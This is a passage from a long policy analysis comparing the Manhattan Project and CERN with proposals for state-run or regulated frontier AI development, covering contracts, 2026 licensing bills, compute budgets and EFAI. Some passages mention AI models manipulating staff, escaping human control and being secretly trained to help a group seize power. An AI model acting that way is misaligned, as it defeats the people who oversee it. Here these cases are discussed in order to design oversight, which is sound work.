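Private companies built and ran most of the Manhattan Project, although calls for a similar project for AI usually sound like calls for the government to take over from business. The history *The Manhattan Project* compares the Manhattan Engineer District, which bought sites, awarded contracts and ordered materials, to a large construction company. The government owned the plants, while firms such as Du Pont did the engineering under contracts that few AI companies would sign today.

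### Du Pont's one-dollar contract

Du Pont, a Delaware chemical company, designed, built and ran the plutonium plants at Hanford, though it had not asked for the job. When Groves approached the company in the autumn of 1942, its engineers spent a week reviewing the research at the University of Chicago. They told him that even on favourable assumptions the odds of regular production in 1945 were poor, according to OSTI's *DuPont Company*. According to the Nuclear Museum, only a call from Roosevelt persuaded Du Pont's president. Groves issued a letter of intent on 1 December, the day before Fermi's team produced the first chain reaction.

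The engineers had good reason to hesitate, because they had to design an enormous plant based on a test reactor that ran at 0.2 kilowatts and chemistry done on half a milligram of plutonium. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's official 1945 account, says that "in peacetime no engineer or scientist in his right mind" would scale up so far in one step.

The government paid all Du Pont's costs plus a fixed fee of one dollar. Critics had called the company a merchant of death after the First World War, and its leaders did not want to be accused of profiteering again. The government also promised to cover losses, because nobody could predict the hazards. According to a passage from Groves's memoir reprinted in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example*, the government paid the dollar soon after Japan's surrender, before the contract had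 run its full term, and auditors asked for 33 cents back. Time's *How to Make a Buck* dates the payment to 1950, so one of the two accounts must have the date wrong.

Du Pont also gave up any patents, as the company wanted and in line with government policy. The history by the Army's Manhattan District records a presidential directive to control the project through patents. Officials added a clause to all later contracts that assigned patent rights to the government, and they renegotiated many earlier contracts.

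Du Pont insisted on "complete control" of the plutonium work. Groves agreed, partly because it spared him from coordinating professors and industrialists. The Chicago scientists, who had invented the process, now had a subordinate role, and relations were tense at first. But because Du Pont would not vouch for the designs, the Manhattan District gave the Chicago laboratory the power to approve every design feature of the pilot plant in Tennessee. The laboratory also reviewed the plans for Hanford.

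The arrangement let each side catch the other's mistakes. Du Pont's engineers gave the first Hanford reactor about 500 more fuel tubes than the physicists thought it needed. When the reactor started up in September 1944, it shut down within a day because the chain reaction was producing xenon, which absorbs neutrons. Operators solved the problem by loading fuel into the extra tubes. If Du Pont had just followed instructions, the delay might have been much longer.

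Du Pont was unusual in refusing a profit. Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman, which ran plants at Oak Ridge, took ordinary management fees. In September 1945 Du Pont asked Groves to find a replacement, and it left Hanford a year later despite a plea from the secretary of war. It returned in 1950 to build reactors for the hydrogen bomb programme, again for one dollar, but only after President Truman confirmed in a letter that national security required it.

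### Suppliers to CERN

Companies have a smaller role at CERN. Its member states fund it roughly in proportion to their national income, and CERN owns its accelerators and employs the people who design and run them. Companies sell it equipment. For the Large Hadron Collider, three manufacturers assembled 1,232 large bending magnets to CERN's design, using superconducting cable that CERN supplied.

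CERN therefore carries most of the technical risk. In September 2008, nine days after the collider started up, a faulty electrical connection between two magnets caused a helium leak that damaged part of the ring. CERN organised the repairs and lost more than a year. Its suppliers make ordinary profits, but they have no claim on the discoveries and no vote on what the laboratory does. Du Pont had far more authority over Hanford than these suppliers have over CERN, but it made no profit from the work.

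| | Du Pont at Hanford | A supplier to CERN | A frontier AI company in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the result | The US government | CERN | The company |
| Who runs the work | Du Pont, subject to scientists' review | CERN | The company |
| Who bears the risk | The US government | CERN for the design, the supplier for its workmanship | Investors, and the public if a model does harm |
| Who profits | Nobody | The supplier, on each contract | The company and its investors |

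### What AI companies bring to the bargain

Groves offered Du Pont a technology it lacked, the reactor, which scientists working for the government had invented. Du Pont also had no plutonium business to lose. In AI, companies own the leading models, employ most of the researchers who know how to improve them, and own or rent the chips. They combine the roles of Du Pont and the Chicago laboratory, so a government that wanted to direct their work would have much less to offer them.

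AI companies also have investors who expect a return. A company that accepted a one-dollar fee and handed over its models would give away most of its value. The American government could try to take the models by law, but the Constitution requires fair compensation for private property, and the price would reflect the revenue the company hopes to earn. The researchers could still resign after the government took the models.

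The state would also find it harder to check the work today. At Hanford, the Chicago scientists understood the reactor at least as well as the contractor did, so they could judge the plans they approved. A government reviewing an AI company's plans would have to find people of similar ability outside the company or hire them from it.

### Five degrees of state control

Governments can gain more control over AI without taking over companies.

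| Degree of control | What changes | What the company keeps | Example or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying services | The state sets terms for its own use | Its models, its plans and its other customers | Pentagon contracts, the Genesis Mission |
| Testing and licensing | The state can delay or block a model | Ownership and daily management | The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals |
| Compulsory priority orders | The state goes to the front of the queue | Ownership, and payment for what it supplies | The US-China Commission's DX rating |
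| Joint venture | The state shares command, and perhaps ownership | A share of both | Aschenbrenner's forecast |
| One state-run project | The state decides what to build and who may build it | Perhaps a contract to run it | Hastings-Woodhouse's scenario, MAGIC |

A government that buys services from an AI company has the same power as any large customer. It can write conditions into a contract or take its business elsewhere, but it can't decide what the company trains next or what it sells to everyone else. The company can also refuse the government's conditions, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon. Buying services is enough if the government mainly wants good AI for its own work, but it does little to protect the public from dangerous models.

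### Licensing and the federal proposals of 2026

Testing and licensing give the state power over products it does not buy. OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models in 2023, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, but the idea then lost favour in Washington. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) dates a change in the debate to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos and its cybersecurity abilities. Until then, the White House had mostly dismissed national security warnings and tried to override state laws on AI safety.

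Congress was slower to respond. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) described three Senate proposals in September, including a "kill switch" bill and Bernie Sanders's call to ban superintelligence. Senators expected none of them to advance. The next day, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Senate leaders that companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". They asked for compulsory, independent audits and binding standards written by the government.

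*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more substantial proposals that existed by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ on who does the testing and what a company must do to pass.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who tests the models | What the company must do |
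|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | Undergo evaluation, with no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Get approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Meet government standards before using a model internally or releasing it |

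FRONTIER is the mildest of the three and has the longest history. Democrat Trahan and Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the first version on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. It came from a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported that the bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version. Without binding standards, that version would fall short of what Americans for Responsible Innovation called the minimum.

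Hashim and colleagues note that MONITOR would put into law something close to what the Trump administration already does. A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A statute would make such arrangements harder for a later president to drop.

The SAFE AI Act would give the government much more control over the companies' work. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, could limit how fast the companies' models grow in capability or how many resources they put into development. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it forbid fully automated AI research. These powers would let the government slow the whole industry without owning any of the companies.

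The draft would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. By contrast, the government protected Du Pont from losses because it had pressed the reluctant company into dangerous work. AI companies have chosen their work and hope to profit from it, so it is reasonable for them to carry more of the risk. Congress would still have to decide what counts as an unintended action and how careful a developer has to be. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies liability as the hardest part to specify in an earlier plan for federal oversight.

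The Institute also warns that compulsory testing is effective only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with new models. It suggests that, with about five frontier companies to examine, the government might test faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors. This supports SAFE's approach to testing over that of the other two bills. But the government would need its own equivalent of the Chicago laboratory, and companies can usually offer experts more money.

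Most of SAFE's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law, which is a long time at AI's current pace. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost immediately, but most of the evaluation system would not yet exist. The present Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill in the next one.

The companies will try to shape whatever passes. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. Du Pont also bargained hard over its contract, but it did not help write the laws for a whole industry.

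### Priority orders and joint ventures

Wartime governments often take control of supplies while leaving companies in private ownership. The Manhattan Project competed with ships, aircraft and synthetic rubber for steel, copper and skilled workers, and officials used priority ratings to rank the orders. The Manhattan District's volume on priorities (1947) describes how these ratings gradually inflated during the war. As more programmes won high ratings, the project needed still higher ones to keep its place. An AI project with a DX rating could have the same problem if the government gave that rating to many other programmes.

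The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the modern basis for such orders. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that a president could use it to make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and to control the distribution of essential goods and services. The government might claim so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. This would be much like nationalisation, although the companies would remain private. A literal reading of the Act seems to allow this, but lawyers disagree about whether a president could do it in practice without approval from Congress or the courts.

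In a joint venture like the one Aschenbrenner expected, a company would share decisions with the state instead of just obeying its orders. Comsat, the satellite company that Congress created in 1962, is a milder American precedent. Private shareholders owned it, with half the shares initially going to telephone and telegraph companies, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors.

With three of fifteen directors, the government can stay informed about the company but cannot control it. The founders of an AI venture would have to settle in advance who decides when the partners disagree about releasing a model, and who owns the weights if the venture ends. Some proposals would add allied governments to the partnership, giving it more owners to satisfy. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores a project shared between governments.

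### Making a state-run project safer

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US government should run a single AGI project, but describes how to make one less dangerous. The project would continually assess how hard it is to control systems more capable than people, and would be prepared to abandon the race if it could not proceed safely. Its leaders would also plan from the start what to do with AGI once they had it.

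The paper proposes seven safety features, including internal audit, protection for whistleblowers and research into verifying international agreements. The most unusual would let any member of the technical staff who saw signs of extreme danger halt a training run through one designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. A longer pause would need approval from more senior staff. Toyota has a similar rule in its factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production.

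Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts with the power to refuse permission. In 1945 a panel of four physicists could only advise the committee that considered how to use the bomb. The AGI board would have to vote at several points:

- before training begins;
- after the main phase of training;
- before staff use the model for work inside the project;
- before anyone gives the model more access to data, computers or other systems.

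At each point, the developers would have to present a "safety case", an argument backed by evidence that going ahead was safe enough, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. American reactor designers must already make a similar case, showing that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

Nobody yet knows how to make such a case for AI much more capable than today's. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a project following these rules would therefore probably have to pause. A single project would have an advantage here, because it could apply one set of limits without worrying about less careful American rivals.

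A government running the project would still worry about China. If it had founded the project to win a race, it would find a long pause hard to defend, especially if its intelligence agencies reported that China was catching up. The plan therefore separates the people who track foreign progress from the people who build AGI, so that the builders cannot exaggerate the threat to justify moving faster. This separation is a sensible response to the mistaken fear of a German bomb, though honest, independent analysts could still be wrong.

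Congress could give the board legal authority, but the project's leaders would control the computers. Under the plan, officials would prepare for an attempt by a group inside the project to seize power using the project's AI. The suggested responses are an emergency shutdown or military intervention. The plan leaves the wider problem of concentrated power for others to address.

### MAGIC's ban on work elsewhere

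In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a single international laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They reason that a model could become dangerous during training, in which case tests of the finished model would come too late. Overseers would therefore need constant access and the ability to abort training. The paper concludes that this requires one facility and a ban on comparable work everywhere else.

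Member countries would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP outside the laboratory. Cloud providers would block larger runs, and governments would track advanced chips and restrict their export to countries that did not comply. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue as before.

Inside the laboratory, researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4, the best model at the time, and try to build equivalents that they could understand and keep within known limits. They would move on to more capable models only if they succeeded. The laboratory would put safety ahead of speed in building advanced AI.

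MAGIC's limit was strict even when the paper appeared. President Biden's executive order, issued the same month, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 100 times the limit. In 2024 Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1, whose largest version it had trained with about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 40 times the limit. A ban today could stop new training runs, but it could not recall models people have already downloaded.

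Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that computing power may become a poor measure of a model's abilities as training methods improve, so they propose lowering the limit over time. But each reduction would bring more ordinary research under the ban and require inspectors to watch more computers. They also concede that a single laboratory might find fewer ways to make AI safe than several competing groups, and suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories as a compromise. They do not address whether countries would agree to these proposals.

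MAGIC borrows from both projects but would need a legal monopoly, which CERN never had, and tighter secrecy than the Manhattan Project achieved. The paper cites CERN as an example of control through concentrated resources, but Fermilab, near Chicago, ran a rival collider until 2011 and was also looking for the Higgs boson. The paper also cites the Manhattan Project as evidence that a very large organisation can keep a secret, although there were Soviet agents at Los Alamos.

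The ban is nevertheless the most coherent part of the proposal. A state-run project that left companies free to continue would only add another competitor. If the purpose is to end the race, someone has to stop the other developers, and Hausenloy and colleagues are unusually open about that.

### Forethought's case against a single project

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a note by the British research organisation Forethought, discusses merging all Western AGI development into one project. Its tentative conclusion is that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, though the overall effect is very unclear.

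A merger would reduce competition among Western companies, and that competition can tempt them to neglect safety. But Forethought thinks the benefit may be small, because regulation could also restrain the companies, and because competitors sometimes push each other to be safer. For example, they look for faults in each other's products and publish safety research to look responsible.

The effect on competition with China is harder to predict. A project that combined all Western chips might gain a larger lead and more time to be careful. But bureaucracy might slow it down, and China might respond by merging its own companies, stepping up its spying or blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Leaders who had justified the project as a race might also refuse to use a lead to slow down.

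A single project could also improve or weaken security. It would have fewer systems to protect and better access to government help. But it would be a more attractive target, and if it grew larger than the separate projects combined, it might have more staff and buildings to guard.

Forethought sees the clearest difference between a single project and several companies in the risk that a small group seizes power. A single project would have no Western competitor with the knowledge to expose wrongdoing, and no commercial reason to sell its best models to the public. It would also work closely with one president. A small group could keep the most capable AI for itself, or secretly train it to obey them, and then use it to seize lasting control. Rules could require the project to share access and accept outside checks, but its leaders might ignore the rules once they were powerful enough. With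 several companies, competition gives each one a reason to sell access even if its leaders have bad intentions.

This is a serious objection to Hastings-Woodhouse's board. A board can stop a project only while the project's leaders still obey the law, and they would be more tempted to disobey it if they had AI that could defeat their opponents. The leaders of a private company might do the same, but they would have competitors with similar models and a government that was not their partner.

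Forethought's conclusion depends on judgements that others may not share. One is that AI is unlikely to escape human control; Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from that cause below 10%. Someone who thought the chance was much higher might accept a concentration of power in exchange for less racing. Another is that governments can regulate several companies reasonably well. Two years later, Congress has passed none of the three proposals, so the well-regulated alternative does not exist yet, and neither does the well-designed single project.

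The note also suggests ways to combine the two approaches. A central project could train and test the basic models, then share its near-best models with private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, companies could stay separate but need a central body's permission to train significantly more capable AI. SAFE's power to limit the growth of capabilities is close to the second option and would not require anyone to merge.

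### Who decides to release a model

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Gibbons (2026) argues that comparisons with nuclear weapons are misdirecting AI policy, and says three areas deserve more attention: command and control, safety, and talk of a new Manhattan Project. She wants to give the US government the space and time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. She finds the nuclear comparison useful in one respect, as a warning about giving one person enormous responsibility.

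An American president can order the launch of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent. Gibbons compares this power to that of the heads of frontier AI companies, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, according to polling she cites, and members of Congress have proposed limiting it for a first strike. In some other nuclear-armed countries, more than one person must agree to a launch.

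She points out that a nuclear strike could kill huge numbers of people within half an hour, while a released model does harm later, when people use it to develop biological weapons or attack vital infrastructure, for example. She adds that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology that its makers release to the public and users can improve.

The comparison is persuasive about the stakes but less so about the decision. A company head usually has weeks to decide, and staff, directors, investors and regulators can all object. If the company keeps the weights and only sells access, it can also withdraw the model later. A president may have only minutes to decide, and nobody can recall a missile after launch. The comparison holds best when a company publishes a model's weights, because it cannot take those back either.

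Moving AI development into one state project would reduce the number of people who can each release a dangerous model, but it would not by itself remove the danger that worries Gibbons. The smaller group might include a president who already has sole authority over nuclear weapons. Hastings-Woodhouse's design handles this better than a simple transfer of command would, because the president could stop a training run alone but would need a supermajority of the board to approve the next stage.

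A licence would apply the same principle to private companies. Under MONITOR, an advanced model could be released only if the company's head wanted to release it and the government approved, much as some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person's consent. The government would not have to own any chips. It could still misuse its veto, for instance by blocking the models of a company that had criticised it. Anthropic's experience with the Pentagon shows that this risk is real, and a company refused a licence would need a quick way to challenge the decision in court.

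## How large a project would have to be

The atomic bomb and the Large Hadron Collider needed government money because no company in the 1940s could have paid for the bomb, and none in the 1990s would have paid for the collider. Technology companies now spend more in a year, mostly on AI, than either project cost in total, so it isn't obvious what government money would add.

### The originals in today's money

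The Manhattan Project had spent about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. More than 80% went to the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford, and about 4% to Los Alamos. In June 1944 the project employed about 129,000 people, roughly two thirds of them construction workers. The total was a little over 0.2% of the civilian labour force. The same share today would be about 400,000 people.

There are two common ways to convert the Manhattan Project's $1.9 billion cost into today's dollars. Consumer prices have risen about eighteenfold since 1945, so the same goods would cost roughly $35 billion today. The project's total cost was also about 0.8% of one year's American output at the time, and the same share of output today is about $250 billion. The second figure is a better measure of how large a national effort the project was.

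The Manhattan Project spent a little over $900 million in its busiest year, when American output was somewhat over $200 billion. The usual figure of 0.4% of output at the peak comes from these two numbers.

CERN is far smaller. It spends about 1.4 billion Swiss francs (€1.5 billion) a year, roughly 0.007% of its members' combined output. The Large Hadron Collider's accelerator cost about 4.6 billion francs, and CERN's share of the detectors added more than a billion. The project would have cost more if CERN had not reused the tunnel from its previous collider. Construction took about 14 years, so the members paid only a few hundred million francs a year for it.

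| | Manhattan Project | CERN |
|---|---|---|
| Cost at the time | $1.9 billion to the end of 1945 | About 1.4 billion francs a year |
| Cost in today's prices | About $35 billion | About €1.5 billion a year |
| Share of output | 0.4% of US output in the peak year | About 0.007% of members' output each year |
| People | 129,000 at the peak | About 2,700 staff and 12,000 visiting scientists |
| Largest single item | A uranium plant at Oak Ridge, about $9 billion in today's prices | The Large Hadron Collider, about 4.6 billion francs without detectors |

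A Manhattan Project for AI would therefore take about sixty times the economic effort of CERN, at least in its peak year.

### Epoch AI's estimate

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for Epoch AI in July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated how much computing power an American national project could muster. They defined a national project as one that the government starts, that pools the private sector's chips, and that spends about as large a share of national output as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. They assumed that the money and political support would be available, and did not predict that such a project would happen.

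They put the Manhattan Project's peak share at about $122 billion a year in today's economy. NASA's share at the height of Apollo was twice that, 0.8% of output, or about $244 billion. The calculation then uses the larger figure, so their "AI Manhattan Project" is really the size of Apollo:

1. The project spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware.
2. It buys chips at the price of Nvidia's H100, then a standard chip for training AI, which performs 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second for each dollar. Performance per dollar improves by 30% a year.
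3. All the chips train one model for 100 days at 40% of their top speed, using less precise arithmetic that doubles the speed.

Multiplying these together gives 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Berg and Ho also made a second estimate by extending the trend in Nvidia's sales to American customers. That trend implied purchases of about $230 billion a year and a stock of chips equal to 27 million H100s, which they said could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days. Their headline figure, 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, lies between the two estimates. It is 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and about 500 times what xAI used for Grok 3, the largest model at the time.

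The two routes give similar answers, which means that companies were already on course to buy about as many chips as a government with an Apollo-sized budget could. The imagined project would gain mostly from using those chips on a single model.

Electricity was the next obstacle. Berg and Ho estimated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Power stations above 3 gigawatts have taken about five years to build. But developers already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and the government could direct it to the project by giving the project's orders legal priority, as the AAA rating did for the Manhattan Project. Berg and Ho estimated that the power plants would cost about $8 billion, a small fraction of the cost of the chips.

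The power figure may be too low. Its listed assumptions include a utilisation of 0.4, the same number used for the share of the chips' top speed that the training achieves. A chip running at 40% of its top speed usually draws much more than 40% of its maximum power. If the electricity estimate was scaled down by 0.4, the same chips at full power would need about 18 gigawatts, and the planned gas plants would supply only half of that.

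The conclusion about timing is based on Epoch AI's finding that the largest training runs were growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, starting from Grok 3 in February 2025, the largest run would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in the second half of 2029. The national project would reach that size at the end of 2027, roughly two years earlier. Berg and Ho thought that pooling without extra money would give the largest project four or five times as much computing and so save about one year.

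They named several things that could go wrong. A war over Taiwan might prompt the project but also cut off its supply of chips. Such a large buyer would push up prices. Developers also normally test a new scale in stages before committing to a full run, and more money can't easily speed that up. This last problem seems serious for a 500-fold increase in under three years.

### What companies spend in 2026

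Private spending has since grown well past the imagined project's budget. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to make $720–740 billion of capital investments in 2026. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. At that rate, they spend the equivalent of the Manhattan Project's entire cost, in today's prices, about every fifteen days.

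| | Yearly spending | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project's peak share, applied to today's economy | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| NASA's peak share, applied to today's economy | $244 billion | 0.8% |
| Four technology companies in 2026 | $720–740 billion | About 2.3% |

The companies' total includes some spending outside AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and some outside the United States. It also leaves out smaller builders and some ways of paying for data centres. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) reports a July estimate of nearly $800 billion from the data firm FactSet, which counts finance leases and customers' prepayments. Neither adjustment changes the comparison much. Even if only half of the four companies' spending went on AI hardware, that would be about $365 billion, more than one and a half times what Berg and Ho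 expected the whole country to spend in an average year.

EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) describes a longer and larger forecast, from a Brookings paper by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh. In its central case, American spending on AI infrastructure averages 3.63% of output a year through 2032, which is nine times the Manhattan Project's peak share, sustained for eight years. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Goddard (2026), in *The Biggest Economic Bet in U.S. History*, put the total at $10.3 trillion and said it dwarfed the railroads and the highway system. Much of this money has not been spent yet, and investors could change their minds.

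### What a state could still add

The argument that AI needs a Manhattan Project because only a government can pay for it no longer holds for the United States. If the federal government added $122 billion a year to what the four companies spend, total investment would rise by about 17%. An Apollo-sized contribution would raise it by a third. If the largest training runs are still growing fourfold a year, they grow by a third in about two and a half months, so the Apollo-sized contribution would bring larger runs forward by roughly that long. The $5 billion committed to the Genesis Mission is less than 1% of one year's private spending.

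Even this probably overstates the government's contribution, because the money would have to buy extra chips and power, which are already scarce. Fitzgerald reports that in October Microsoft cut its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion because other firms were late delivering capacity. A government bidding for the same equipment would, to some extent, only take it from the companies or raise its price.

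Pooling existing chips would add much more computing power to a project than extra money would. A project that took over most of the chips American companies now own separately could train a much larger model than any one of those companies could. But the companies use many of these chips to answer customers' questions, and the customers' payments help fund the next data centre. A government that took the chips for 100 days would have to persuade or compel the owners to give them up and replace the lost revenue.

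The government's legal powers over permits, priority orders and federal land would help whether or not it ran the laboratory. Using them would also cost far less than $122 billion, so a large state budget looks like an expensive way to get what companies lack.

Berg and Ho's project needed three years of spending to finish by the end of 2027, but nobody has started it. A project started now would have to rely on chips that companies have already bought.

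There are still reasons to want a state project besides adding money, such as security or control over who uses the result. People with those goals should probably argue for taking over or regulating the private effort, since a separate public project would need hundreds of billions of dollars a year just to keep pace.

### EFAI's 100 million hours

Europe has much less private spending to build on. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) says that the participating countries are "planning" to give EFAI 100 million GPU-hours a year on public supercomputers for five years. A GPU-hour is one hour's work by one chip.

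A year has 8,760 hours, so this equals about 11,400 chips running without pause. The announcement does not give the type of chip, which matters a great deal. If they were H100s, each could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its top speed. At 40% of that speed, the yearly total is:

100,000,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Berg and Ho's assumption about less precise arithmetic doubles this to about 3 × 10²⁶. EFAI would have rather less computing in a year than xAI used to train Grok 3, and would need some of it for experiments.

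The leading companies rarely publish the size of their training runs, so any comparison with 2026 requires extrapolation. If the largest runs have kept growing fourfold a year since Grok 3, the largest in late 2026 would use about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

| | Computing (FLOP) | Years of EFAI's allocation, on H100s |
|---|---|---|
| EFAI, one year | 3 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| Grok 3, released in February 2025 | 4 × 10²⁶ | About 1.3 |
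| Largest run in late 2026, if the trend has held | 5 × 10²⁷ | About 17 |
| Berg and Ho's national project | 2 × 10²⁹ | About 670 |

Counting chip-hours gives almost the same answer for the national project and requires no assumption about speed. Running 27 million H100s for 100 days takes 65 billion chip-hours, or 650 times EFAI's yearly allocation.

EFAI will probably get better chips than H100s. *AMD to power Europe's next-gen LUMI-AI supercomputer* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Finland, one of EFAI's founders, is due to host a new public supercomputer, LUMI-AI, which will use AMD's MI430X. AMD is also one of EFAI's founding private partners. If EFAI's average chip did five times the work of an H100, a frontier run would take about three and a half years of computing instead of 17. The Commission has also promised to speed up approval of an allocation that may add to the countries' computing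 hours. Even doubling the total would leave EFAI well short of the frontier, which would have advanced in the meantime.

### What a CERN-sized budget would buy

EFAI's initial funding is less than one year of CERN's budget, and the laboratory has to spread most of it over five years. If governments gave an AI laboratory as much as they give CERN, and it spent a full year's budget on chips and the buildings for them, it would have nothing left for salaries. At Berg and Ho's prices, the chips could perform between 2 and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a 100-day run, about a twentieth of the extrapolated 2026 frontier.

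Saving up a budget over several years would not help, because chips get about 30% better for the money each year while the largest training runs quadruple in size. CERN could pay for its collider slowly because nobody else was about to build a better one. Physicists also expect to use the collider until about 2041, whereas Berg and Ho assume that AI chips lose all their value in four years.

At the same prices, catching up would cost roughly $32 billion (€28 billion), enough for hardware that could perform 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days. This estimate is crude, but people who have made detailed plans ask for similar amounts. The Centre for Future Generations wants €30–35 billion over three years, which is a third of the EU's seven-year research fund, according to its *Why EU's AI development needs a CERN moment*. In June 2026 the AI researcher Jakob Uszkoreit said that building a European AI would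 take €50 billion, largely to pay for data centres that are available quickly (*KI-Pionier Uszkoreit will europäische KI bauen*, 2026).

Europe could afford either sum. Spending €10–12 billion a year would take about 0.06% of the EU's output, a far smaller effort than the Manhattan Project but still seven or eight times CERN's budget. It would be less than a tenth of what Meta alone plans to invest in 2026. A laboratory with that much money might train one model near the frontier, but it would then need more money to train the next.

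In theory, the AI gigafactories, with about 100,000 chips each, come closer to the necessary scale. If each chip did the work of five H100s, one gigafactory could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, not far below the extrapolated frontier of late 2026.

But the Commission wants the gigafactories running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). On the same trend, a frontier training run would by then use about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, more than ten times what one site could supply. All seven together might provide over half of that compute, if engineers could train a single model across them and no other customers used them during the run. So Europe also has more to gain from pooling than its separate budgets suggest, but it would face much the same difficulty in doing so.

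Funding for the gigafactories is uncertain. When bidding opened in July, only about €1 billion of the planned €30 billion was firmly committed, and the chips would still come from American companies (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*).

### Whether new methods matter more than scale

EFAI's founders do not propose to compete on size. The Élysée's text has the heading "Beyond Large Language Models" and describes projects that are too long-term for venture capital and need too much computing for a university. On this view, a frontier training run is the wrong comparison for EFAI, because the laboratory would be looking for methods that make such runs unnecessary.

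The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, is a good precedent. Uszkoreit and seven colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced it in 2017. They trained the larger version of their model on eight GPUs in three and a half days, or 672 GPU-hours. EFAI could repeat that run almost 150,000 times a year. The discovery took more computing than that one run, because researchers try many things that fail, but the total was still tiny by today's standards.

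Better methods also reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of performance. Ho and other Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that such improvements had halved it about every eight months, though the true figure could have been anywhere from five to fourteen. At eight months, a seventeenfold gap would close in a little under three years. EFAI could then match a late-2026 frontier model with a single year's allocation of H100s. But the companies would have the same improvements and far more chips, so EFAI would still be behind unless it found something they had missed.

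It is also hard to know whether a new method works without trying it at a large scale, because many ideas help a small model but do little for a large one. EFAI should have enough computing power to test ideas at a much larger scale than most universities can, and perhaps to convince somebody with more chips that an idea is worth a full trial. Even Uszkoreit, who helped make an important discovery in modern AI at low cost, thinks nine years later that a European competitor needs €50 billion.

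The Manhattan Project had a similar division between ideas and production. Los Alamos cost about $1.3 billion in today's prices up to the end of 1945, close to EFAI's starting budget. The plants that made the uranium and plutonium cost more than twenty times as much, and without them Los Alamos would have had a bomb design but no fissile material. A CERN-sized budget can pay for an AI laboratory on the scale of Los Alamos. If that laboratory found a better method, Europe would still need tens of billions of euros to use it at full scale.

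## What each comparison implies for relations between countries

A national project large enough to overtake the AI companies would alarm other governments. They might hurry to catch up, try to stop it or ask to join. People who cite the Manhattan Project mostly expect a race, while people who cite CERN expect countries to share. Both groups leave out parts of the history that don't fit what they expect.

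### The American project after Germany dropped out

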